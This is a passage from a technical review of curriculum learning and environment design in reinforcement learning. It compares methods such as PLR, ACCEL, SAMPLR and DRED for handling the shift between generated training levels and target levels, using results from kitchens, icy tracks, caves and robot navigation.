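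The agents scored poorly in the test kitchens. With the best of three network designs, those trained with a version of PAIRED averaged a reward of 13.1, compared with 4.2 for DR, 0.7 for robust PLR and 0.6 for ACCEL. Agents trained on the five test kitchens themselves averaged 216.8, or about 11 soups per episode. DR's agents made about one soup every five episodes.

We can't attribute this whole difference to shift. The agents that scored 216.8 had trained in the same kitchens they were tested in, so they could memorise what to do. About a quarter of the random training kitchens were also unsolvable, and an agent gets no reward until a soup is delivered. Many agents may therefore never have learned to cook properly in any kitchen. PAIRED's lead also depended on the network. With a simpler network, it scored 0.5, below DR's 2.8.

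The PAIRED agents are the most interesting because their returns did level off in training, while their scores in the test kitchens stayed far behind. Ruhdorfer and colleagues call this difference a generalisation gap, but in this report's terms it is closer to a shift gap plus a generalisation gap, since the generated and human-designed kitchens come from different distributions. The agents did worst in kitchens with narrow corridors or long distances between items.

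Ruhdorfer and colleagues suggest that mismatch partly explains why their agents worked poorly with unfamiliar partners. The generated kitchens were often open and simple, they say, while the test kitchens demand other kinds of cooperation. They offer this as a hypothesis and don't measure how much the two groups of kitchens differ. They also didn't train an agent on many different kitchens in the style of the test ones, which would have let them separate the effect of the wrong kitchens from the effect of a hard game.

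The closest thing to such an agent comes from *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025). Its generator starts from the walls of the five standard kitchens, places the pots, plates and onions at random, and rotates the result. Ruhdorfer and colleagues retrained these agents and tested them on a different target, 32 kitchens made largely by mirroring, rotating and squeezing simple layouts. The agents' average reward was 0.46, compared with 13.1 for DR and 19.9 for PAIRED on the same kitchens. The analysis, which Ruhdorfer and colleagues describe as preliminary, suggests that levels built around one target can be the wrong levels for another, even within the same game.

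### Poor scores with other causes

*Kinetix* suggests that adaptive methods can fail to improve on DR even without the kind of conflict that exists in the caves. In preliminary runs, PLR and ACCEL were no better than DR on its 74 hand-made physics tasks. Its random generator can produce all of these tasks, the agent sees the complete scene, and the goal is always to make a green shape touch a blue one while keeping it away from red ones. A single policy could in theory be optimal in every task, so changing how often each one comes up shouldn't change what the agent ought to do.

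The learner may also be the cause of poor generalisation. Obando-Ceron and colleagues used the same simulator and improved zero-shot generalisation without changing the rules that choose the levels. They instead made the two changes to the learner described earlier, a cap on the size of its parameters and a different way of predicting value. Together, these changes helped under PLR, ACCEL and a third method that favours levels the agent solves about half the time. In the largest tasks, the cap accounted for most of the improvement.

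If changing only the learner raises the score on held-out levels, a low score there isn't enough to diagnose a shift. The agent's score on its own training levels helps to distinguish a shift from trouble with learning. In the largest Kinetix tasks, unmodified PLR agents also had low returns on their training levels, which points to trouble with learning. ACCEL's agents in the caves did very well on their own levels but badly on the target, which points to a shift. Both problems can occur together, and robust PLR's middling score of 0.42 on its own caves may be an example.

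A high score on generated levels can also be misleading. In *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?*, Gilewicz, Galus and Wojdas (2026) found that for three of five four-legged robots, the training method that performed best on random terrain did not perform best on held-out terrain.

### A case where adaptive generation wins

By contrast, Furelos-Blanco and colleagues found that robust PLR and ACCEL, the two methods that did worst in the caves, far outperformed DR on their 150 hand-designed problems when few of the random training problems were solvable.

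These agents differ from those in the caves in two ways. They see their instruction, and most of the levels they need to avoid are unsolvable, so regret scores filter them out.

One of their variants shows that drift is not always harmful. It began with single-room levels that held one object and came with a one-step instruction, and anything more complicated had to come from random changes. By the end of training, its levels had moved a long way from where they started, and its agents did about as well on the hand-designed problems as agents trained with the other adaptive methods. Those problems were much more complex than the starting levels, so in this case the drift moved the training levels towards the target.

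## What can be done when the target distribution is known?

Someone who knows the target distribution can draw every training level from it. This removes the shift, but it also removes the curriculum, and in the fruit task agents trained this way earned only a third of the best possible return. Several methods are designed to keep a curriculum without teaching the agent the wrong probabilities.

### Naive grounding

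The simplest fix is naive grounding, which Jiang and colleagues used in the fruit task. It always draws the aleatoric parameters from the target distribution and lets the curriculum control the other parameters.

This is enough if the hidden parameter affects only the final step. Which fruit is right doesn't change how the agent crosses the rooms, so the agent has no special skill to practise in apple levels.

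Black ice is different because the car can't see it in advance, so it also has to learn how to drive once it starts to slide. If a curriculum makes ice common, the car may learn to drive very slowly on dry roads, but if naive grounding keeps ice as rare as it is at deployment, the car gets little practice at handling it.

Jiang and colleagues built this problem into a racing game in which each tile of a track is icy with probability q, the track's ice rate. They draw q for each track from a Beta(1, 15) distribution, which has a mean of 1/16, or about 6%, and puts most ice rates close to zero. The probability that q exceeds z is (1 − z)^15, so about 3.5% of tracks have an ice rate above 20%, and only about one in 2,100 has a rate above 40%.

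### SAMPLR

SAMPLR (Sample-Matched PLR) lets the curriculum choose icy tracks but corrects what the agent learns from them. It builds on robust PLR and needs two copies of the simulator. When it replays a track, each step works as follows:

1. The agent drives on the chosen track. Its history so far is τ.
2. The method computes the posterior distribution of the ice rate given τ, with the target distribution as the prior.
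3. It copies the car's exact position and motion into the second simulator, then redraws the ice on all unvisited tiles from the posterior.
4. It applies the agent's action in the second simulator and records the reward and the next state. Jiang and colleagues call this a fictitious transition.
5. The agent learns from the fictitious transition, while the original track supplies the history for the next step.

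After the car has visited N₊ icy tiles and N₋ dry ones, the posterior is Beta(1 + N₊, 15 + N₋), with a mean of (1 + N₊) / (16 + N₊ + N₋).

Suppose the curriculum picks a track with 40% ice. At the start, the car hasn't visited any tiles, so the second simulator puts ice on about 6% of the track's tiles, and the agent doesn't learn to expect ice everywhere. If 8 of the first 20 tiles are icy, the expected rate for the remaining tiles rises to 9/36, or 25%. If all 20 are dry, it falls to 1/36, or about 3%. The agent therefore skids far more often than it would on typical tracks, but at each point it learns from the odds that would apply at deployment after the same history.

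Jiang and colleagues compare this with off-belief learning, a method for training agents to cooperate with strangers. Agents that train together can develop private codes, in which a partner infers something about the game's hidden state from an arbitrary move. A curriculum can create a similar code. If it favours icy tracks, being on a track at all becomes evidence of ice. Training on fictitious transitions removes that evidence by treating every track as if it came from the target distribution.

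### What the theorem guarantees

The training objective behind SAMPLR is

U_D(π) = E[U(π | τ)], with histories τ drawn from training

Here U(π | τ) is the expected return from that point on, averaged over the correct posterior for the hidden parameters. The curriculum affects which histories occur, but not the value of an action under the objective after a given history. Since a policy can choose its action separately for each history, the best policy for this objective is also best under the target distribution, at least for histories that occur in training.

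In their main theorem, Jiang and colleagues prove that, if SAMPLR reaches equilibrium, the policy's return is within some small ε of the best possible for the histories that arise in every target level, including rare ones. An ordinary guarantee would cover only the average return, which allows large mistakes in rare conditions. For example, a policy that loses 50 points in one level out of 1,000 loses only 0.05 on average.

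"Best" still means best given what the agent could know. On the first corner of an icy track, the best policy may be to drive as if the road were dry, because most tracks are dry. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee a good result on every icy track.

The theorem also assumes that the learner comes close to an optimal policy, that the curriculum finds the levels with the highest regret, and that the posterior is correct. In practice, PLR can only estimate regret with a score. The proof also requires a policy that can use its whole history, but the network that Jiang and colleagues describe for the car has no memory, so it can't count the icy tiles it has passed. The racing experiment therefore tests whether the method works under conditions that the theorem doesn't quite cover.

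### The icy-road experiment

The researchers trained agents with four methods, using ten runs per method and 5 million steps per run. They then tested the agents on Formula 1 tracks, which are longer and more complex than the training tracks. A car earns up to 1,000 points for covering a whole track and loses 0.1 points per step. It cannot accelerate or brake on ice. The ± figures in the table are standard errors.

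| Ice at test time | DR | Robust PLR | Naive grounding | SAMPLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target distribution | 581 ± 23 | 543 ± 21 | 618 ± 6 | 616 ± 6 |
| 20% of tiles | 332 ± 63 | 323 ± 60 | 363 ± 15 | 393 ± 13 |
| 40% | 95 ± 41 | 43 ± 38 | 75 ± 39 | 195 ± 11 |
| 60% | −76 ± 24 | −115 ± 12 | −79 ± 25 | −1 ± 17 |
| 80% | −131 ± 11 | −151 ± 6 | −139 ± 9 | −111 ± 7 |

On the target distribution, SAMPLR and naive grounding did equally well, so the extra practice on ice didn't make the SAMPLR agent too cautious. When the ice was increased to 40%, SAMPLR scored more than twice as much as any other method, though still less than a third of its score under normal conditions. At 80%, no agent covered enough of the track to make up for the time penalty.

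Jiang and colleagues report that SAMPLR's improvement is statistically significant at 40%, 60% and 80% ice, with p < 0.001 for the first two. The standard errors suggest somewhat less certainty, since SAMPLR leads domain randomisation (DR) by about 2.4 standard errors at 40%, 2.6 at 60% and 1.5 at 80%.

If only one track in 2,100 has more than 40% ice, SAMPLR's extra 120 points on such tracks add less than 0.1 to the average return. Naive grounding would do just as well for someone who cares only about the average and trusts the estimate of how common ice is. It is also faster, since a SAMPLR run took 42 hours and a run of any other method took about 24. SAMPLR makes more sense if a failure on ice would have serious consequences, or if the roads may turn out icier than expected.

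Agents trained with robust PLR met less ice per tile driven than agents trained with DR or naive grounding. This is surprising because a method that looks for difficult levels would be expected to pick icy tracks and train an overcautious driver. The researchers' explanation is that a dry track is easier and offers a higher return, so an agent that drives badly on it loses more return. A track covered in ice may offer little return to any driver, which would limit the regret. The curriculum therefore probably made the agent too optimistic about ice. Robust PLR had the lowest average in every row of the table.

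SAMPLR uses the same kind of score, but its agents encountered more ice in training than the other methods' agents did. One possible reason, which Jiang and colleagues don't test, is that SAMPLR computes the score from fictitious transitions. An icy track can leave the car in an awkward position, but the redrawn road ahead usually has less ice, so a good recovery can still earn a high return.

### Importance weighting

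An older way to correct for a shift is importance weighting, which statisticians also use in supervised learning. In reinforcement learning, it gives level x the weight

w(x) = p(x) / P_Λ(x)

Averaged over the training distribution, the weighted returns equal the average return on the target:

Σ P_Λ(x) w(x) V_x(π) = Σ p(x) V_x(π) = J(π)

Importance weighting works for any training distribution that gives some probability to every target level. *OFFER* (Ciosek and Whiteson, 2017) uses it to train agents on rare but important events, such as winds that can crash a helicopter. The method alternates between improving the policy with weighted updates and changing how often the simulator produces each condition to reduce the variance of those updates.

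They tested it on a version of mountain car, a standard task in which a car must get out of a valley. In 1% of episodes, the landscape shifts and all penalties are 1,000 times larger. Suppose, for simplicity, that the total penalty is 1 in an ordinary episode and 1,000 in a rare one. The average penalty is then 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 10.99, and rare episodes account for 91% of it. If training makes the rare event happen 80% of the time, the weights are as follows.

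| Episode | Share at deployment | Share in training | Weight | Cost × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99% | 20% | 4.95 | 4.95 |
| Rare | 1% | 80% | 0.0125 | 12.5 |

The last column, weighted by the training shares, still averages 10.99. But the standard deviation of a single episode's result falls from about 99 to 3, so the learner needs far fewer episodes to tell whether a change to the policy helps.

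In the experiments, OFFER learned to produce the rare event about 80% of the time when the agent could see which kind of episode it was in, and about 90% when it couldn't. It did much better than ordinary training in both cases. When the agent could see the kind of episode, ordinary training improved on the common episodes but made almost no progress on the overall average. The case where the agent couldn't see it is more relevant here, because the rare event was then an aleatoric parameter and the weights kept its odds correct.

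Weights reduce variance in this example because training concentrates on the episodes that contribute most to the average. If a curriculum rarely includes such levels, weights increase variance instead. In the earlier example, where one type of cave makes up 10% of deployment but 0.1% of training, each such cave gets a weight of 100. In a batch of 1,000 training levels, there is a 37% chance that this type doesn't appear and a 37% chance that it appears exactly once. By a common rule of thumb, (Σw)² / Σw², the batch is only about as informative as 92 levels drawn directly from the target.

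The problem gets worse when a level contains many hidden details, because their weights multiply. Suppose each tile is icy 6.25% of the time at deployment but 40% of the time in training. A single dry tile then has a weight of 0.9375 / 0.6, or only about 1.56. But a stretch of 20 tiles is completely dry 28% of the time at deployment and about one time in 27,000 in training, so a dry stretch has a weight of about 7,500.

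*Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a tutorial on learning from previously collected data, describes the same difficulty. Multiplying weights over successive steps makes the variance grow exponentially, and it can even be infinite. In *Robust Importance Sampling for Rare Events via Constrained Gaussian Mixtures*, Lorek, Nowak and colleagues (2026) restrict the sampling distribution to keep the variance finite, but note that this doesn't guarantee stable estimates from a fixed number of samples.

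Some methods avoid the long product of importance weights. *FIRE* (2022) trains an agent to place services and backups on a network whose servers occasionally fail. It simulates failures more often than they really occur and weights each transition separately. SAMPLR needs no weights because it replaces each outcome with one drawn according to the target distribution.

### Curricula that end at the target

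Another option is to let the training distribution differ from the target at first and bring it closer as the agent improves. In self-paced reinforcement learning, the next training distribution P_k solves

minimise KL(P_k ‖ p), subject to J_k(π) ≥ δ and KL(P_{k−1} ‖ P_k) ≤ ε

J_k(π) is the agent's average return under P_k. The method moves the training distribution as close to the target as it can while keeping that return above a chosen threshold δ and limiting the size of each move. If the agent learns well enough, it eventually trains on the target distribution.

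This doesn't help much with tasks that are rare in the target. *Risk-Aware Curriculum Generation for Heavy-Tailed Task Distributions* (Koprulu, Simão et al., 2023) therefore adds a second curriculum that looks for rare tasks with low returns and gives the agent extra practice on them. In one experiment, the agent had to steer through a door whose position and width followed a heavy-tailed distribution, so extreme values were fairly common. An agent trained on tasks drawn directly from the target improved quickly but soon plateaued. Combining the two curricula gave the highest average return by the end, while prioritised level replay (PLR) didn't beat direct sampling in the median run.

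The extra practice continues to the end of training, and the policy updates don't correct for it. That would be risky with black ice, but here the agent observes the task parameters, so by the posterior argument the extra practice doesn't change the best policy. It can still have a downside. In a second experiment, landing a spacecraft under varying gravity and wind, the method did better in difficult conditions but not in the easiest ones. Koprulu and colleagues suggest that it spent too little of its practice on easy tasks.

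*Train Hard, Fight Easy* (2023) also gives its agent extra training on high-risk tasks without telling it which task it faces. But it aims to maximize average return on the worst tasks, so a policy that is too cautious for the target distribution as a whole may be right for that objective.

Self-paced methods also need a sensible measure of the distance between distributions. Koprulu and colleagues assume that the target belongs to a known family of distributions, and warn that the method may learn a poor policy if this assumption is wrong. *Curriculum reinforcement learning with measurable task representation learning* (2026) instead learns a representation in which distances reflect how similar tasks are. This could be useful for mazes, where moving one wall can change the whole route.

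### What the designer has to know

*Unsupervised Environment Design for Zero-Shot Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* lists three requirements for SAMPLR. The designer must identify which parameters change the desired behaviour, know the distribution of those parameters at deployment, and have a simulator that can start from any state, including mid-episode. It describes the third requirement as reasonable but the first two as rarely practical.

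In the caves, for example, moss and lava are the obvious parameters to ground, but where they belong depends on their walking distance to the exit, which depends on the walls. A designer could use a form of naive grounding in which a curriculum chooses the walls and a program then measures the distances and places the moss. But the program would need data on how often moss grows at each distance in real caves, which may not be available. The curriculum would still choose the walls, so the layouts could be wrong too.

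SAMPLR would be even harder to apply. On the icy road, the tiles are independent once the ice rate is fixed, so computing the posterior requires only two counts. In a cave, the method would have to generate, at every step, complete caves that agree with everything the agent has seen, in the right proportions. Jiang and colleagues suggest learning the posterior from example trajectories, and learning a model of the environment if the simulator can't reset to a given state. Their experiment used an exact posterior and a perfect simulator, so it doesn't show how well SAMPLR would work with learned versions.

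Naive grounding requires only sampling the hidden parameters from the target distribution. Importance weighting requires the probability of each condition under both distributions, but not a simulator that can restart in the middle of an episode. Errors in the estimated target distribution affect every method. If the total variation distance between the estimate and the true target is 0.1, the earlier limit on the loss applies with a distance of 0.1, no matter how closely the method matches the estimate.

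Later work has relaxed the second requirement by replacing the known distribution with a sample from it. *Grounded Curriculum Learning* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) trains a navigating robot on a mixture of real and generated tasks. With probability ε, the next task is one of the given real-world tasks, and otherwise a generator trained on those tasks produces one. *GACL* (2025) keeps this rule. If the given tasks represent the target well, the total variation distance between the mixture and the target can't exceed about 1 − ε, so using real tasks half the time would limit it to about 0.5. Mixing in real tasks reduces the shift but, unlike SAMPLR, doesn't correct what the agent learns from the generated tasks.

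In tests with a simulated robot, Wang and colleagues' method succeeded 81.85% of the time, which they report as 6.8% better than an earlier curriculum method that used no real tasks. The result is encouraging but hard to attribute to the mixture, because the new method also chose tasks using the robot's previous performance, which the earlier one didn't. The success rate is also an average of only three runs, and the "real" tasks came from a benchmark's level generator.

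## What can be done with a limited sample of target levels?

A team that has surveyed a few hundred caves doesn't know the full target distribution, but it has examples of target caves. Data-regularised environment design (DRED), which Garcin and colleagues developed for this situation, fits a generative model (a program that learns from examples how to produce new ones) to the given levels and uses it to make more. The team doesn't have to know p(x), or even which features of a cave matter, but it does need a fair sample from p(x) and a simulator that accepts any setting.

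### Fitting a model to the given levels

DRED can work with any generative model. Garcin and colleagues used a variational autoencoder and call this version VAE-DRED. An autoencoder is a pair of neural networks. The encoder compresses a level x into a list of numbers z, its latent code, and the decoder tries to rebuild the level from the code. In a variational autoencoder, the encoder maps each level to a distribution over codes, with a mean and a spread for each number, and the decoder works from a code drawn at random from that distribution.

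The two networks train on the 512 given caves before the agent starts learning. They maximise

E[log p(x | z)] − β KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z)), averaged over the given levels x

- q(z | x) is the range of codes that the encoder assigns to level x.
- p(x | z) is the probability that the decoder, starting from code z, gives to the level's actual contents.
- p(z) is a fixed reference distribution, normally a bell curve centred on zero.
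- β sets how much the second term counts.

The first term rewards accurate rebuilding. With that term alone, the encoder could give every cave an isolated code and the decoder could memorise the 512 caves, so codes between them would decode to rubbish. The second term pulls all the ranges towards the same region and keeps them wide enough to overlap, so the decoder has to produce sensible caves from the codes in between.

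Neither term refers to moss, but the model can still learn the rule because a code that captures the exit's location also helps predict which tiles are moss.

Garcin and colleagues tried 100 configurations and kept the one that scored best on caves set aside for validation. Training each configuration took about 25 minutes on a laptop with a graphics processor. The chosen β was about 0.045, a small value that favours accurate reconstruction.

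### From two caves to a new one

While the agent trains, DRED alternates between making levels and replaying them. To make new levels, it works as follows:

1. Pick random pairs of given caves.
2. Encode both caves in a pair and take several intermediate points between their codes.
3. Decode each point into a new cave.
4. Let the agent play the new cave without learning from it, and discard the cave if the agent never reaches the exit.
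5. Score the cave by the error in the agent's value estimates, as in prioritised level replay (PLR), and add it to the buffer if it beats the lowest-scoring generated cave there.

The 512 caves form 130,816 pairs, so the supply is practically unlimited. DRED could also draw codes at random from p(z), but Garcin and colleagues interpolate because interpolation gives better levels. A likely reason is that each code has 1,024 numbers, so most possible codes are far from those of the 512 caves used to train the decoder.

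The decoder draws the tiles first, then puts the start on a walkable tile and the exit on another. Every cave is therefore valid, though some can't be solved. When the model rebuilds the given caves, which are all solvable, a little over 80% of the copies are still solvable, compared with a little over 70% of interpolated caves. The decoder chooses each tile separately once it has the code, so a single misplaced wall can close a corridor. Even an error rate of 1% per tile would put about two wrong tiles in a 15×15 cave.

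Step 4 removes the unsolvable caves, along with any solvable ones that are still too hard for the agent. It doesn't remove caves with moss in the wrong places, so DRED relies on the model having learned the pattern of moss placement. Garcin and colleagues found that the solvable samples they looked at tended to follow this pattern.

### Letting generated levels in gradually

Because some generated caves will be off-target, DRED controls how often the agent trains on them. It extends the PLR formula with a mixing coefficient η:

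P_Λ(i) = (1 − ρ) [ (1 − η) P_S(i) + η P_B(i) ] + ρ P_C(i)

P_S and P_C are the score and staleness distributions from before, but here they cover only the given caves. P_B also ranks by score and covers the whole buffer, including the generated caves. The coefficient η rises steadily from 0 to 1 over the course of training. With the staleness share ρ at 0.3, as in the cave experiment, the agent's training levels come from these sources:

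| Point in training | η | Given caves, by score | Given caves, by staleness | Whole buffer, by score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 70% | 30% | 0% |
| Halfway | 0.5 | 35% | 30% | 35% |
| End | 1 | 0% | 30% | 70% |

Averaged over the run, at least 65% of the draws are given caves, and the agent still trains on caves from the survey at the end. VAE-DRED is therefore much more conservative than "train on generated levels" suggests.

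### Results in the caves

VAE-DRED had the best average score on all three test sets. The table compares it with the best of the methods covered earlier and with a variant, EL-DRED, that makes new caves by random edits.

| Test set | VAE-DRED | EL-DRED | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out caves | 0.82 ± 0.02 | 0.77 ± 0.05 | 0.68 ± 0.03 (PLR) |
| Edge cases | 0.74 ± 0.05 | 0.67 ± 0.11 | 0.37 ± 0.21 (domain randomisation) |
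| Large caves | 0.37 ± 0.06 | 0.27 ± 0.07 | 0.12 ± 0.09 (domain randomisation) |

VAE-DRED's agents escaped from 95% of the held-out caves, compared with 79% for PLR. The lead in score is about nine standard errors, which is too large to be due to chance. The comparison is fair because PLR had the same 512 caves to learn from.

The VAE-DRED agents scored 0.92 on the given caves, almost the same as the uniform agents, but their score dropped by only 0.09 on held-out caves, compared with 0.25 for the uniform agents. Their shift gap was 0.00 ± 0.04. VAE-DRED therefore reduced overfitting without the shift that other generators caused.

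VAE-DRED's divergence from the given caves was also the lowest of any method that doesn't sample uniformly, at 0.11, compared with 0.29 for PLR. Part of this difference probably comes from the sampling rule. PLR concentrates most of its draws on one cave at a time, while VAE-DRED ranks the whole buffer with a temperature of 1, which spreads them much more evenly. EL-DRED, at 0.16, is a better comparison for judging the learned model.

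The edge cases help to settle whether sparse moss or overfitting held the uniform agents back there. VAE-DRED's agents faced the same sparse moss in the same new layouts and still scored 0.74, compared with 0.32 for uniform sampling. The moss was therefore not too sparse to be useful, and overfitting looks like a large part of the uniform agents' trouble. (The generated caves may also have varied more in how much moss they had, which would have been useful practice.)

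On the large caves, VAE-DRED's agents succeeded 46% of the time, compared with 16% for domain randomisation. The decoder only generates caves of the original size, so the agents had never trained on caves this large.

### The learned model or the gradual mixing?

VAE-DRED differs from ACCEL in how it makes caves and how it mixes them into training, and two comparisons help separate the effects of these differences. EL-DRED keeps VAE-DRED's mixing schedule but replaces the autoencoder with ACCEL's random edits. It scored 0.77 on held-out caves, only 0.05 below VAE-DRED. According to Garcin and colleagues, the version of ACCEL that starts from the given caves differs from EL-DRED only in keeping η at 1 throughout. It scored 0.49.

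The gradual mixing therefore accounted for an improvement of 0.28 and the learned model for 0.05. The smaller improvement is also less certain. In the paper's tables, the average scores of VAE-DRED and EL-DRED don't differ significantly on any test set, although in a separate analysis a VAE-DRED run is significantly more likely to beat an EL-DRED run than to lose to one.

This result is somewhat surprising for a method whose main selling point is a learned model of the target. Garcin and colleagues take it as evidence that off-target levels do the most harm early in training. That may well be right, but a constant η of 1 changes the amount of practice on generated caves as well as the timing. Over a whole run, it draws from the full buffer twice as often as the rising schedule. Holding η at 0.5 throughout would change only the timing, but they didn't try this.

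They also didn't test the learned model without the schedule. If it did nearly as well as VAE-DRED, that would mean good levels don't need to be introduced gradually and the schedule mainly protects the agent from bad ones. The model's contribution would then be larger than 0.05.

In a similar gridworld, random edits to the given levels seem to be enough for most of the benefit, provided that the given levels still make up a large share of training. I am less confident of this for a simulator that reads its levels from a long configuration file, because a few random changes can easily break the file, whereas changing three tiles in a gridworld leaves a recognisable cave. A learned model should matter more in such a simulator, but DRED was not run on one in these experiments.

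### The same idea in robotics

Grounded Curriculum Learning (Wang et al.) also fits an autoencoder to a set of reference tasks, but chooses new tasks differently. As in PAIRED, a teacher earns rewards for tasks in which an antagonist outperforms the student. The teacher picks a latent code of 32 numbers, which the decoder turns into a map, instead of placing obstacles one by one. The teacher also sees the previous task and how the student did on it, so it can make the next one easier or harder.

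The teacher may pick any code, including one far from every reference task, where the decoder is least reliable. With fixed probability ε, training uses a reference task instead, which limits how far the curriculum can drift. *GACL* keeps this design and adds a second problem, in which a four-legged robot moves over rough ground under low obstacles. The table gives success rates on test tasks.

| Training method | Wheeled navigation | Four-legged robot |
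|---|---|---|
| No curriculum | 76.16% | 72.34% |
| Curriculum designed by an expert | 76.83% | 74.12% |
| CLUTR, a latent-space method without grounding | 76.67% | 74.65% |
| GACL | 81.85% | 79.21% |
| GACL without reference tasks | 76.36% | 74.10% |
| GACL without the student's past performance | 77.69% | 75.94% |
| GACL without the record of past tasks | 79.86% | 77.31% |

GACL beat CLUTR by 5.2 percentage points in navigation and 4.6 with the four-legged robot. The gains of 6.8% and 6.1% in the paper's summary are relative. The navigation results are identical to those in the 2024 paper, including the standard deviations, so the two papers report the same experiment, not a replication.

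Removing the reference tasks from training hurt performance the most in both problems. This ablation is labelled "without grounding", but the autoencoder had still learned from the reference tasks, so the robot benefited from practising on them directly. The two simplest navigation methods in the table trained only on reference tasks and did about as well as GACL did without them, so the gain appeared only when training combined reference tasks with the grounded model.

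GACL's success rate has a standard deviation of about 2.5 points between runs, so the smaller differences, such as the two-point drop from removing the record of past tasks, could easily be noise. The shift itself also seems to have done little harm here. CLUTR, with no grounding, did no worse than training on the target tasks without a curriculum, whereas ACCEL in the caves scored less than half as much as uniform sampling. The same behaviour, going round the obstacles, probably works on most navigation maps, much as it does in mazes.

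Both papers used procedurally generated tasks in place of real ones and gave the teacher no information about how the generator worked. Wang and colleagues split the navigation tasks 70/30 between training and testing, and explain that large collections of real scenes were not available. They also ran the trained policy on a physical robot, where it completed some courses but failed "from time to time", which they attribute to differences in physics and robot models.

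*Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* uses a similar safeguard when a foundation model generates the levels. It reserves a fixed 20% of every update for the target environment, and the agent's results there also guide what the model generates next. *GACL* lists its fixed ε as a limitation and suggests adjusting it as the robot learns. DRED offers one such schedule, but neither paper compares it with a fixed share of the same average size.

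### Blending terrain

Yu, Xu and Liu (2025), in *ADEPT*, apply a different generative model to off-road driving. A diffusion model learns to turn noise into realistic examples by removing the noise step by step. ADEPT adds noise to several existing terrains, takes a weighted average of the noisy versions, and has the model clean up the result. The weight of each terrain is

w = exp( −(s − s*)² / σ² )

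where s is the robot's current success rate there, s* is the success rate that the designers consider most useful for learning, and σ sets how sharply the weight falls. If s* is 0.5 and σ is 0.2, a terrain where the robot succeeds half the time gets a weight of 1, and one where it succeeds 90% of the time gets only 0.02. The blend therefore leans towards terrains of suitable difficulty.

The more noise ADEPT adds, the more the generated terrain can differ from its sources, so it adds more when the existing terrains are too alike. In the paper's experiments, the resulting policy outperformed policies trained on procedurally generated terrain and on natural terrain. But the starting terrains can come from any source, including a procedural generator, so how realistic the generated terrains are depends on what the model learned from.

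### When a blend of two target levels isn't a target level

Interpolation assumes that whatever lies between two target levels is also a target level. A small task from Rimon and colleagues shows how this can fail. The agent has to find a hidden goal somewhere on a half-circle. If two goals are 30 degrees apart, the point halfway between them is almost on the arc, at 97% of the radius. If they are at opposite ends of the arc, the halfway point is the centre of the circle, where there is never a goal.

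Rimon and colleagues trained agents on a limited number of goals and compared two ways of generating more. The first took random weighted averages of latent codes. The second, kernel density estimation, puts a small bell curve around each known code and draws new codes from those curves, which keeps the new codes close to real examples. Kernel density estimation worked better, and the researchers suggest the empty interior of the half-circle may be the reason.

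An autoencoder can avoid this if its codes follow the arc, so that halfway between two codes is halfway along the arc. VAE-DRED's results suggest that its latent space did this well enough for the caves. But DRED pairs caves at random, however different they are, and pairing each cave with similar ones might be safer when the target consists of several distinct families.

### How many levels are enough?

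The half-circle experiment also varied the number of training goals, and generated goals helped only in the middle of the range. With 10 training goals, agents did badly with or without generated ones, because the sample was too sparse to show where goals could be. With 20 or 30, the density method improved the average return modestly. With 40, ordinary training was already close to optimal.

Where this range lies for a harder task is difficult to predict. The half-circle has a single dimension, the angle of the goal. For kernel density estimation in d dimensions, Rimon and colleagues use a bound on the error of the estimated distribution that shrinks with the number of levels n as

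(log n / n)^(α / (2α + d))

where α, at most 1, describes how smoothly the true distribution varies. Take α = 1 and ignore the logarithm. Halving the bound then takes 2^(d+2) times as many levels, which is 8 times as many in one dimension and 4,096 times as many in ten. For a simulator with hundreds of parameters, this would be hopeless.

If the target levels lie close to a flat surface with fewer dimensions, the researchers prove a second bound in which the exponential term depends on that smaller number of dimensions. This formalizes the earlier argument that target levels share regularities. The bound is only an upper limit, and real levels may lie on a curved surface or none at all, so a team can't use it to decide how many caves to survey. Garcin and colleagues used 512 caves throughout and didn't test whether 50 would have been enough.

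A team that doesn't have even 50 target levels may find recordings of the real system easier to get. Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization*, study a method that chooses the distribution of simulator parameters under which such recordings are most likely. They prove that, under certain conditions, the estimate converges to the true dynamics as the data grow. One condition is that the data can distinguish between the possible distributions. If a recording shows only how fast a robot accelerates, for example, a heavy robot with a strong motor looks the same as a light one with a weak motor, and more recordings of the same kind won't help.

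### Bias in the sample

A generative model reproduces the gaps in its sample along with the patterns. Some gaps occur by chance. If a family of caves makes up 1% of the target, a random sample of 512 levels has a 0.6% chance of missing it completely, but if the family makes up 0.1%, the chance rises to 60%.

Even when a rare family gets into the sample, interpolation dilutes it. Suppose 5 of the 512 caves belong to it. Only 10 of the 130,816 possible pairs contain two caves from the family, so almost every new cave with a parent from the family has its other parent from outside it. The five originals stay in the buffer, but few of the generated caves offer the same kind of practice.

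Survey bias is a worse problem, because a larger sample doesn't fix it. Imagine that moss marks the exit in dry caves but grows far from it in flooded ones, and that the surveyors could enter only dry caves. Moss would mark the exit in every cave the model generated, no matter how many there were. The agent would then search in the wrong places in flooded caves.

None of the usual measurements would reveal this, because the shift gap and the divergence both use the given levels as their reference, and held-out caves from the same survey would be dry too. VAE-DRED's shift gap of 0.00 is reassuring only because a program drew its 512 caves from the true target distribution, which is not possible in a real survey.

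The edge cases show that some gaps in the sample are harmless. VAE-DRED's agents coped with layouts and moss densities that were practically absent from the sample, because following the moss was still the right thing to do. A sample that lacks variety is much less dangerous than one that lacks a rule the agents need to learn.

If the team knows how its sample is skewed, it can correct for this before fitting the model. For example, if flooded caves make up 20% of the target but only 2% of the survey, the team could give each flooded cave about twelve times the weight of a dry one. This doesn't work when the survey contains no flooded caves.

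### Using the sample as a check

A small sample can also be more useful for judging policies than for building a generator. In *Stronger Generalization Guarantees for Robot Learning*, Agarwal, Veer and colleagues (2021) allow for the possibility that the generator is wrong. In one of their examples, it makes hollow cylinders, but the robot has to grasp mugs. They draw many training sets from the generator, train one policy on each, and test all the policies on the real mugs. They then weight the policies, and the robot uses one drawn according to those weights.

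The weights come from minimising a limit on the expected failure rate in new environments:

failure rate ≤ ( √(C + R) + √R )², where R = [ KL(q ‖ q₀) + log(2√N / δ) ] / 2N

- C is the average failure rate on the N real environments.
- q is the chosen set of weights, and q₀ gives all the policies equal weight.
- δ is the chance, over the draw of the real environments, that the limit doesn't hold.

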